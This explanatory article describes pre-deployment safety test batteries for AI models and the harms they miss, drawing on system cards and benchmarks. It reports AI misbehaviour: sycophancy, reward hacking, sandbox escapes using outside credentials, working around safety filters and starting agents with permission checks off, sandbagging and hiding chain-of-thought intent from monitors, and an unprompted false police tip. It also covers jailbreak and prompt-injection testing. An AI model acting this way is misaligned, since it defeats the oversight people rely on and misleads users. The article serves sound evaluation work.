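# Fixed Pre-Deployment Test Batteries for AI Models and the Effects They Do Not Test

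## What is a fixed test battery, and what is an untested effect?

A fixed test battery is a set of tests that evaluators choose before they examine a product and apply in much the same form to every new product of its kind. Companies that build large AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run a battery on each major new model before releasing it. Government institutes and outside firms sometimes run their own. The developer considers the results when deciding whether to release the model, and usually reports them in a document called a system card. An untested effect is any effect of the product that no test in its battery would reveal.

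In April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released an update to its model GPT-4o. Its behavioural tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. In wider use the model proved sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started. One reason the company missed the problem, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that no test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

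### The parts of a battery

A battery starts from a hazard list, the harms that its designers decided to test for. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, help with acquiring weapons and "self-proliferation", the ability of a model to break out of its environment and run copies of itself elsewhere. They described the list as non-exhaustive. The designers write test items for each hazard. Each item is a single prompt, a task or a scenario, with a rule for scoring the result. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, applies the rule. A threshold separates a pass from a fail, and a decision rule sets what the developer does next.

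Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the same process in four steps. Evaluators work out the routes by which a system could cause harm, design "proxy tasks" that stand in for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks, and take some action, such as holding back the release, if it can. The tasks have to be proxies because evaluators can't let a model attack a real power station to see whether it succeeds. If they cannot get the model to do the proxy tasks, they treat it as unlikely to be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this conclusion follows only if the evaluators thought of all the relevant routes to harm.

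Suppose the hazard list includes fraud, and the designers write a prompt in which a user asks for an email that appears to come from the payroll department and will get staff to type their passwords into a page the user controls. The grader, a second AI model with written instructions, scores an answer 0 if it contains an email a fraudster could send and 1 if it does not. The fraud section has 200 such prompts, and the evaluators collect five answers to each because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. If 992 of the 1,000 answers score 1, the model being tested gets 99.2% and passes the 99% threshold.

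A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on that section, so the designers add a second section of similar but harmless requests. One is a request for a notice warning staff about password-stealing emails, and refusing it scores 0. Under the decision rule, the developer may release the model if it passes both sections, and otherwise must train it further or add a filter. The model passes both, and the developer releases it.

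Real batteries contain sections much like this one. OpenAI publishes results from a standard set of prompts and a harder "challenge" set. An automatic grader checks whether the model produced unsafe output and, separately, whether it complied with benign requests. The scores depend on many small decisions. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports advice from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that results can shift when designers switch from open-ended to multiple-choice questions or reorder the answer options. The company also recommends checking AI graders against human experts. In the invented example, a grader that wrongly passed three bad answers in 1,000 would turn a fail into a pass.

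A battery's decision rule matters as much as its items, because adding a test does little if nobody has to act on the result. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's "blocking" safety tests, the ones that could stop a launch, dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users. The company also tested for deception and hallucination (confident false statements), but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release. It has since committed to treating such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

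### Fixed tests and open-ended search

The alternative to a fixed battery is to give someone the model and let them look for problems. In an interview published by Lawfare, a speaker contrasted structured benchmarks with exploratory evaluations, in which you give an expert a system and see what they can do with it in ten hours. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term "open-ended assessments" for work in which outside assessors typically choose their own methods. AI models can also do some of this searching. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes "auditor agents", AI systems that try to provoke misbehaviour in another model and adapt each new attempt to its last response.

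OpenAI's review of GPT-4o included open-ended testing. Experienced staff talked to each new model in what they called "vibe checks", and some said the update felt slightly off, which was a hint of the problem that the formal tests missed. The company released the update anyway because the measured results were positive.

In practice, the two methods inform each other. When an audit finds a gap in OpenAI's test battery, the company confirms the finding and then writes a fixed test for it. Much of a hazard list therefore consists of problems that someone has already seen.

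One reason to fix the tests is to compare models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives results from Gray Swan, a testing company that ran 25 scenarios on models from many developers. Gray Swan was measuring reward hacking, where a model exploits a gap in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a rate of 0.8%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. If each company had picked its own scenarios, nobody could tell how much of that difference came from the models and how much from the scenarios. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public tests with one of the firm's own to compare how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

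Another reason to fix the tests in advance is that they can be repeated. A developer that runs the same items on each version of a model can see whether an old fault has come back. An outsider with the items and settings can check the published figure. An expert's ten hours of exploration are much harder to repeat, since another expert would follow different leads.

Fixing the tests in advance also stops people from choosing them after they have seen the results. Suppose a model is so close to a threshold that it has a 50% chance of passing any one version of a test. A developer who tries five independent versions and publishes the best result has about a 97% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.5⁵). Medical researchers register the outcomes they will measure before a clinical trial for the same reason. The protection depends on the commitment, because a developer that privately picks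 its own list, or trains its model on the test items, can still produce flattering scores. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game.

### Four kinds of untested effect

Effects escape a battery for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Sometimes a battery tests for a harm, but not under the conditions that cause it. The invented fraud test uses single prompts, so it would not show how the model responds to a user who starts with innocent questions about payroll and works towards the fraudulent email over several messages. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how a model may respond well at first and give harmful information once the user has gradually shifted the context. Food testing can have the same gap. Scientists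 may feed a new product to healthy rats for ninety days and look for signs of poisoning, but they could miss a substance that harms only people with damaged kidneys. Testers can deal with this kind of gap by adding conditions, although there are always more conditions than anyone can test.

A known harm may also have no test. Sycophancy in GPT-4o is an example, since OpenAI's own published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The conventionally bred Lenape potato is a close parallel from food. Breeders released it in 1967 as a good potato for making crisps, and withdrew it in 1970 after chemists found high levels of toxins called glycoalkaloids. Scientists had long known that potatoes contain these toxins, but breeders at the time did not routinely measure them. The remedy is fairly simple, which is to write a test for the harm and give it some weight in the release decision.

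Some harms go untested because nobody thought of them. Outsiders rarely see everything a developer considered, so it is hard to be certain of an AI example, but Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* describes a plausible one. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the message as spam, and the police never received it. Anthropic may well have had a general test for models overstepping their task, but a test item about false tips in murder cases seems unlikely. The food example is much graver. In 1989 more than a thousand Americans fell ill, and some died, after taking L-tryptophan, an amino acid sold as a food supplement. The supplement had not gone through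 a battery of the kind described here, but no battery could have included a test for the illness, eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome, because it was new to medicine.

Nobody can write a test for a harm they have not imagined. The remaining options are open-ended search, broad measurements that might pick up something odd, and arguments that the list of harms is good enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) attempts the last of these. It argues separately about "known" and "unknown" misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its developer does not want), and it treats "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a claim that needs its own defense.

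Some effects appear only when very many people use a product, or use it for a long time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week. A reaction that affects one user in a million each week would reach 500 of them, while a trial with a few thousand users would probably never show it. A user may also enjoy a flattering answer today but be worse off after six months of them. A forum copy of the account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), includes OpenAI's admission that it relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Similarly, kiwi fruit reached American shops in the 1960s, but doctors did not publish the first report of an allergy to it until 1981, by which time a great many people had eaten it.

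Shevlane and colleagues exclude from their scope what they call structural risks, a related group of effects that depend on how AI systems interact with social, political and economic forces. They say that testing a model reveals less about these risks because so much of the cause lies outside the model. For effects of wide or long use, the main remedy is monitoring after release.

### Unintended and unanticipated effects

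An unintended effect can still be anticipated, though people often use "unintended" and "unanticipated" interchangeably. An effect is unintended if the developer did not aim for it, and unanticipated if no test would reveal it and nobody had thought to list it. OpenAI did not intend to make GPT-4o sycophantic, but it had anticipated that a model might become so.

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, a habit that was unintended and, as far as anyone can tell, unanticipated. 9to5Mac quotes the company's view that a single "little goblin" could be "harmless, even charming". OpenAI traced the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded such language. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex,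 the company's coding tool, and added an instruction to restrain it.

The goblins show that not every surprise is dangerous. They also show that training for one quality can change behaviour well outside it, and the next such change may not be harmless. An unintended effect can also be one that testers fully expect. Developers do not usually set out to teach a chatbot to break into computer systems, but they know that it may acquire some of the necessary skills in training, and they test for them. A critic who says that a product has unintended effects therefore leaves open whether anyone foresaw them and whether the battery has a test for them.

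### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do when evaluators try to get its best performance, and a propensity is what it tends to do when left to itself. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to test whether a model is able to cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to use that ability. They suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves on its own.

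Capability and propensity call for different tests. To measure capability in the fraud example, evaluators might undo the model's refusal training, give it details about the target company, and see how convincing an email it can produce. One excellent email is enough to show that the model has the capability. A failure is less conclusive because the evaluators may not have found the right way to draw the ability out, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that this can lead evaluators to believe falsely that a model is incapable. To measure propensity, evaluators leave the released version as it is and count how often it writes the email. The resulting rate applies to the particular prompts and settings they used. A model with a rate of 0.8% on blunt requests may have a very different rate on polite requests, or late in a long conversation.

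Developers now put considerable effort into testing propensity. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests they had run on each other's public models, and Anthropic described its main interest as "model propensities for harmful action". Most of the AI surprises in this section also concern propensity. For example, it was clear without a test that GPT-4o could flatter people, but OpenAI had no measurement of how often it would.

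### Why compare AI models with genetically modified foods?

Many industries test new products before sale, and Shevlane and colleagues mention food alongside drugs, airliners and cars. Genetically modified (GM) foods, which come from organisms whose DNA scientists have altered directly, are an especially close comparison because the dispute about them is similar. GM foods were new when they went on sale in the 1990s, and regulators settled on a fairly standard set of tests, organised around a comparison with a conventional food that people already eat safely (the principle of substantial equivalence). Critics replied that altering a plant's genes might change it in ways nobody had thought to measure, and that passing the listed tests could not rule this out. Critics of AI testing now make much the same argument about training a model. The dispute over GM foods has lasted some thirty years,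 long enough to examine what the tests caught and missed.

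## What do the batteries run on AI models before release contain?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it covers refusals, weapons, hacking, AI research, alignment and other topics. It follows much the same plan as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which was published three weeks earlier and runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic released the next pair on 9 November, as announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

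Evaluators first have to decide which version of a model to test. Anthropic takes snapshots at different stages of training and also has a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Evaluators can use the helpful-only version to test capability and the finished product, with its filters on, to see how the model will behave for customers. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent (a model that operates software by itself), it left out the extra safeguards it applies in production. Poor scores on those tests may therefore overstate the risk to the public.

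### Harmful requests

This part of the battery is most like the payroll example because it pairs harmful requests with harmless ones, but it also includes whole conversations. The Mythos 5.1 card has additional test sets on child safety, self-harm, eating disorders, political bias and elections. In Anthropic's recent cards, another AI model usually scores the answers against written criteria.

Opus 5.5 rarely refused a harmless request. It gave safe answers to single harmful requests slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 5, and Anthropic traces the drop mainly to questions about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it handled the topic of biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled surveillance and influence operations worse. Anthropic compares these scores with those of earlier models and decides whether the differences matter, without a published pass mark.

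A weak score may lead to a change outside the model. Mythos 5.1 also handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models, but Anthropic found that it did better on claude.ai, where the company puts safety instructions before each conversation. A business that builds a product on the model would have to write such instructions itself.

The tests of agents use similar requests but give the model tools. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 refused the smallest share of malicious requests and helped with the largest share of legitimate security work, probably because a model that more readily treats users as well-intentioned will help with more requests of both kinds. The evaluators also test for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a webpage or file that the agent reads.

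One agent test, which scores how well a model can plan and run a covert influence campaign against simulated people, does have a threshold. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated (models now score so near the top that it barely separates them) and because simulated people may not react as real people do. Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic could have raised them before running the test. A threshold offers less protection if the developer can set it aside after seeing the score.

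### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Some of the tests are automated. The ones for CB-2 in the Mythos 5.1 card include designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered versions of a virus's outer shell will still package its genetic material. Tasks like these have measurable answers, so a program can do much of the scoring.

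Other tests need human participants. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the November system card, quotes the results of an exercise that gave participants 16 hours to work on a difficult problem with Mythos 5.2. One problem concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the other concerned rare earths. Both problems are proxies, in Barnett and Thiergart's sense, for dangerous work.

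Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and analysing data, but it overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work and cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

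Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic has not explained what higher number would have changed the answer. The complaint seems right to the extent that the numbers matter at all, because readers who learn that 15 days falls short still don't know whether 30 would. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method will catch a sudden jump in ability before it happens.

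Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as a CB-1 model, like Mythos 5.1, largely by comparing the two. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Because of this classification, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

### Cyber-attacks

In the cyber tests, a model has to find flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws. The scoring can be fairly objective because an exploit either works or doesn't. Anthropic ran four main capability tests on Mythos 5.1, including one that used the Firefox browser. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its card, though Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop new kinds of attack.

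A later test used 1,829 vulnerabilities that people had already found and published. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them and that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3%. Using known flaws makes the test easy to score. The score doesn't directly measure how many unknown flaws a model would find, although it is presumably a good indication.

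Anthropic reports cyber capability separately from the risks it assesses under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks. The cyber scores mainly affect how strictly Anthropic filters users' requests. Help Net Security reports that in Fable 5.2, a filter blocks requests for tasks such as penetration testing, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Testers then attack the filters by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get round a model's safeguards. For Opus 5.5, they found no evidence of a jailbreak that Anthropic would rate as critical.

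### The automation of AI research

Developers worry that models able to do AI research could speed up the creation of more capable models, leaving less time to test each one. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development that it can attribute to AI. It judges this using research tasks, an index that combines many benchmark scores, internal measures of speed, and an account of where the model falls short of human researchers.

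In September, Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was still far from being able to replace the company's scientists and engineers, and that the company's measures did not show a sustained doubling. Mowshowitz had already argued in *Claude Opus 5* that the tests in this area were fully saturated and that Anthropic was deciding based on "vibes".

That judgement was soon questioned. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, published a study of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the study's central estimate as about 1.9 times and its range as roughly 1.3 to 3. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought from reading the study and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold. Four days after the study was published, Anthropic released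 Mythos 5.2 without declaring that it had crossed the threshold.

A range of 1.3 to 3 does not show whether the true figure is above or below 2. Better measurement would not fully solve the problem, because the threshold concerns what happens to a company when thousands of people and AI agents work together for months, and no item in a battery can reproduce that. Someone therefore has to judge whether the threshold has been crossed, using the tests as partial evidence.

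### Honesty and alignment

Anthropic's main alignment test, which it calls an automated behavioural audit, puts the model in simulated situations and scores how it behaves. AI systems do much of this work. Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026).

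A more specific test checks whether a model will escape its sandbox, the closed-off environment where developers run it so that its mistakes do no damage outside. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and set more than 1,800 tasks. The model could solve most of them only by escaping, so the acceptable response was to leave those unsolved. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, which is about 56 of them. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5 in 39%. This is a large improvement on these scenarios in a few months.

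The honesty tests include factual questions that the model must answer without looking anything up. Evaluators count wrong answers separately from admissions of ignorance, because a model that always guesses gets more answers right but also misleads people more often. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 guessed more than Mythos 5 and had a slightly lower overall score. Other tests pressure the model to state something it knows is false. Mythos 5.1 gave in more often than recent Claude models, usually when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

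The alignment assessment also includes evidence from outside the set tests. Anthropic's staff use new models before release, and the company monitors that use. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate aim.

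All this feeds into an overall rating of the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe. Anthropic raised that rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 because it had become less certain after the disclosure of incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, not because of a bad audit score. Opus 5.5 then achieved the best audit results of any model Anthropic had tested, but the rating stayed at "low". Anthropic evidently does not think that a good audit can outweigh those incidents.

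### How OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra differs

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, covers many of the same topics in seven points. It addresses hacking, jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful requests and alignment. It has no separate point on biological weapons or the automation of AI research, which are prominent in Anthropic's summary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, has covered both, though.

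The clearest difference is in cybersecurity, where OpenAI has formal levels and Astra was its first model to reach the highest, Critical. Given the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released Astra, with stronger protections that it describes as layered. It says it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters its conversations, and looks for abuse afterwards. OpenAI also added an alignment evaluation before internal use and can block its own staff from using a model based on the results. This is useful because a model that can break into computers may be dangerous well before it goes on sale.

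OpenAI also ran Astra on more than 54,000 tasks in a simulation based on its staff's use of Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation starts from work people wanted done, whereas Anthropic's audit uses scenarios devised by people or AI systems. The simulation may therefore include situations that a scenario writer would not think of, but it probably includes few rare emergencies.

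OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. Developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of bad intentions, and Astra had more control over what it wrote there. It could also underperform on purpose without being noticed when testers told it to. Anthropic tests for similar skills and found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing side tasks undetected.

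The two companies also differ in how much they publish. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's April 2026 card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's "giant doorstops". Longer cards give outsiders more to check, though they don't make a model safer. Readers could not rank Astra against Opus 5.5 even if both cards were equally detailed, because the two companies ran different tests.

### A public battery: AILuminate

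MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, designed AILuminate to make that kind of comparison possible. Version 1.0 appeared in December 2024, and MLCommons has since extended the benchmark to other languages. It covers twelve categories of hazard:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes and sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
- weapons capable of indiscriminate harm
- suicide and self-harm
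- hate, defamation and breaches of privacy
- intellectual property
- sexual content
- specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice

Version 1.0 has 24,000 prompts in English. Half are for practice, and MLCommons has published 1,200 of these as a sample. It keeps the other half hidden and uses it for official results, so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. A group of AI models adapted for the purpose decides whether each response breaks the benchmark's written standard.

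The grades depend mostly on a comparison with a reference rate of unsafe answers, which MLCommons took from small, openly available models that did well on the test. The right-hand column shows what each grade would mean if that rate were 2%, an invented figure.

| Grade | Rate of unsafe answers | With a reference rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | Below 1% |
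| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

A model must give fewer than 12 unsafe answers to 12,000 prompts to be graded Excellent. No model achieved this in the first round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was graded Very Good and GPT-4o was graded Good. A grade of Good means that a model is roughly as safe as the reference models, which is less than a buyer might assume.

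AILuminate is a purer example of a fixed battery than anything in the system cards, and an outside body controls both the prompts and the graders. It is also much narrower. Version 1.0 sends single messages to a chatbot, so it has nothing like the sandbox test, and it does not measure whether a model could design a virus or speed up AI research. Developers are unlikely to learn from it whether their most capable model is safe to release, but it could well be useful to a company choosing a chatbot.

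### What outside evaluators add

Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 itself. Outside testers can bring skills that a developer lacks and have less reason to want a good result, but they still depend on the developer for access.

METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 for its ability to speed up AI research. METR had ten business days of access through an API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model, and ran five tasks. One was a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR was not paid. It wrote the summary of its results, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR said it did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could fairly say that the testing was consistent with its own conclusion, but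 the testing was much less than an audit.

Evaluators sometimes get more access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version, and could read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also answered questions about its safety claims. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication.

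An outside body can also check a developer's argument instead of retesting the model. METR (2026), for example, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Such a review can find a wrong conclusion drawn from a sound test, which adding more prompts to the test would not reveal.

METR's staff spent months on the November study of research at Anthropic and saw a great deal of internal evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the fact that there were redactions. Although the evaluators knew far more than they did in the ten-day test, readers have to take more on trust. This may be unavoidable while the best evidence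 is also commercially valuable.

Government institutes also have access to models. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, alongside METR and the firm Frontier Design. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. Both institutes have relied on voluntary agreements with developers and can draw on government expertise in areas such as weapons and cyber-attacks, which companies may find hard to hire.

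Government institutes may also search a product for weaknesses rather than run a list of prompts. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. About half the time, an attacker who combined these flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the computer it was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

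Outside testing can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. While one partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and included it in the system card.

### Which parts the rules fix

Developers' own rules determine much of a battery's structure. Anthropic's policy requires its evaluators to examine chemical and biological weapons, the automation of research, and misalignment, and it sets the thresholds. In its first risk report under the current version, Anthropic says it concentrates on a small number of especially salient catastrophic risks. OpenAI's framework serves a similar purpose. But a company can revise its own framework, and a threshold phrased in words leaves it plenty of room for interpretation.

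The European Union has gone furthest in specifying what developers must examine. Its AI Act puts duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
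- cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation

The last of these may help explain why Anthropic has thresholds for influence campaigns. Signatories must also look for other serious risks their particular model could pose, so the hazard list is not entirely fixed.

The Code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations but does not prescribe test items or pass marks. Developers choose suitable methods, such as question sets, simulations or studies of how much a model helps people. They must also run open-ended tests to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of what a model can do, evidently because the drafters did not think a list of known hazards would be enough. Signatories must normally bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe.

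American rules focus more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they need not use any. In 2024 the governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required yearly third-party audits. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company meets both the Californian law and the European Code.

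NIST's AI 800-2, which CAISI published in draft in January 2026, offers voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks for language models. It covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the purpose, how to run it, and how to analyse and report the results. Guidance like this might affect a reader's confidence in a score more than another thousand prompts would. The draft leaves the choice of hazards to the evaluator.

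### What stays the same and what changes

The broad headings of the system cards change little from one Claude model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, from July, opens with the same policy evaluations as the September cards, and Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the description of training in November. Conclusions carry over as well. In July, Anthropic judged Opus 5 against Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no worrying new traits.

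The test items change much faster, sometimes because models have become too good at the old ones and sometimes because an incident has exposed a gap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions new alignment tests with longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. OpenAI checks that each new model resists an archive of old attacks, and also uses its latest automated attackers to look for new ones.

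Companies may revise a card after publishing it. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and by 22 September it had updated some of the alignment tests and corrected scores on a health benchmark that it had run with the wrong settings, according to OpenAI's change log (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 has a similar log. Anthropic replaced results on a reasoning test because it had originally shown scores from the public set of questions.

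Frequent revision keeps a battery relevant, but new results can't be compared with those of earlier models unless the developer runs the new test on the old models too. Anthropic did this with its sandbox scenarios, and OpenAI added Astra's results on the revised alignment tests to its card. Retesting old models takes extra work and becomes impossible once the developer no longer keeps them available.

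## Which harms and conditions of use do the batteries leave out?

Coverage is the share of relevant harms and conditions of use that a battery examines. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because that would require a complete list of the harms a model might cause and the ways people might use it. Researchers have still found large gaps, both by comparing the tests with a list that someone else drew up and by changing one condition of use at a time to see whether the scores change.

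### Where hazard lists come from

Many of the hazards in a system card come from threat models, which describe how a model could contribute to serious harm. A threat model for terrorism might start with an attacker who needs a weapon and a plan, and the resulting tests would measure how much a chatbot helps with each. Mackenzie Rice of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which campaigns against violent extremism online, noticed that a lot of AI safety work on terrorism took this form. In an interview in The Wayfinder's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, she explains that her team wanted to study an earlier stage, when someone's motivation to cause harm is still developing. The foundation's Elevate benchmark tested 11 chatbots for the risk at that stage. A threat model that starts with an attacker will tend to miss this risk, because the user is not yet an attacker.

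Developers also base tests on past incidents. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system cards include tests for known faults, such as agents bypassing explicit denials, hiding obstacles from the user or carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. Nobody can dismiss such tests as far-fetched, but a harm counts as an incident only after someone notices it and traces it to the model. Someone will soon report an agent that deletes a company's database, but if a million people became slightly worse at making their own decisions, each would have little to report.

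Laws can force developers to test for harms they would otherwise skip, but laws tend to concentrate on severe harms. The European Code of Practice deals with "systemic risks", which Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Bench-2-CoP* as severe, Union-wide threats to public health, safety, democracy or the environment. A chatbot that gave bad advice to people with eating disorders could do a lot of damage without meeting that description.

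Ease of scoring also affects what the batteries leave out. When Artificial Analysis launched its safety index in December 2026, it referred to recent incidents in which models had pursued their goals persistently, with harmful side effects. The index, however, tests refusals, including whether they hold up against common tricks. The firm calls this a first step, and it is a sensible one, because a grader can recognise a refusal in seconds, while the side effects of an agent's work may take much longer to find.

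Some tests are also dangerous to run. Ryan reports that after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. This was probably right, but it left fewer tests of models with internet access, which many agents now have.

### Counting the gaps

Prandi and colleagues measured how well public benchmarks cover the 13 capabilities and nine propensities that concern the European Union in its Code of Practice. The capabilities include hacking and evading human oversight, and the propensities include discriminating against people and colluding with other AI systems.

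They started with the benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google used in their public reports, and excluded tests of coding and mathematics as having little direct relevance to safety. They then selected BBQ, which tests for social bias; TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit false statements; and three general tests of knowledge and reasoning. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total.

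A language model then matched the questions to the items on the European list, and the researchers checked its matches against a sample of 597 questions that human experts had labelled. In the average benchmark, 61.6% of the questions relevant to the list concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question in the collection tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI on its own.

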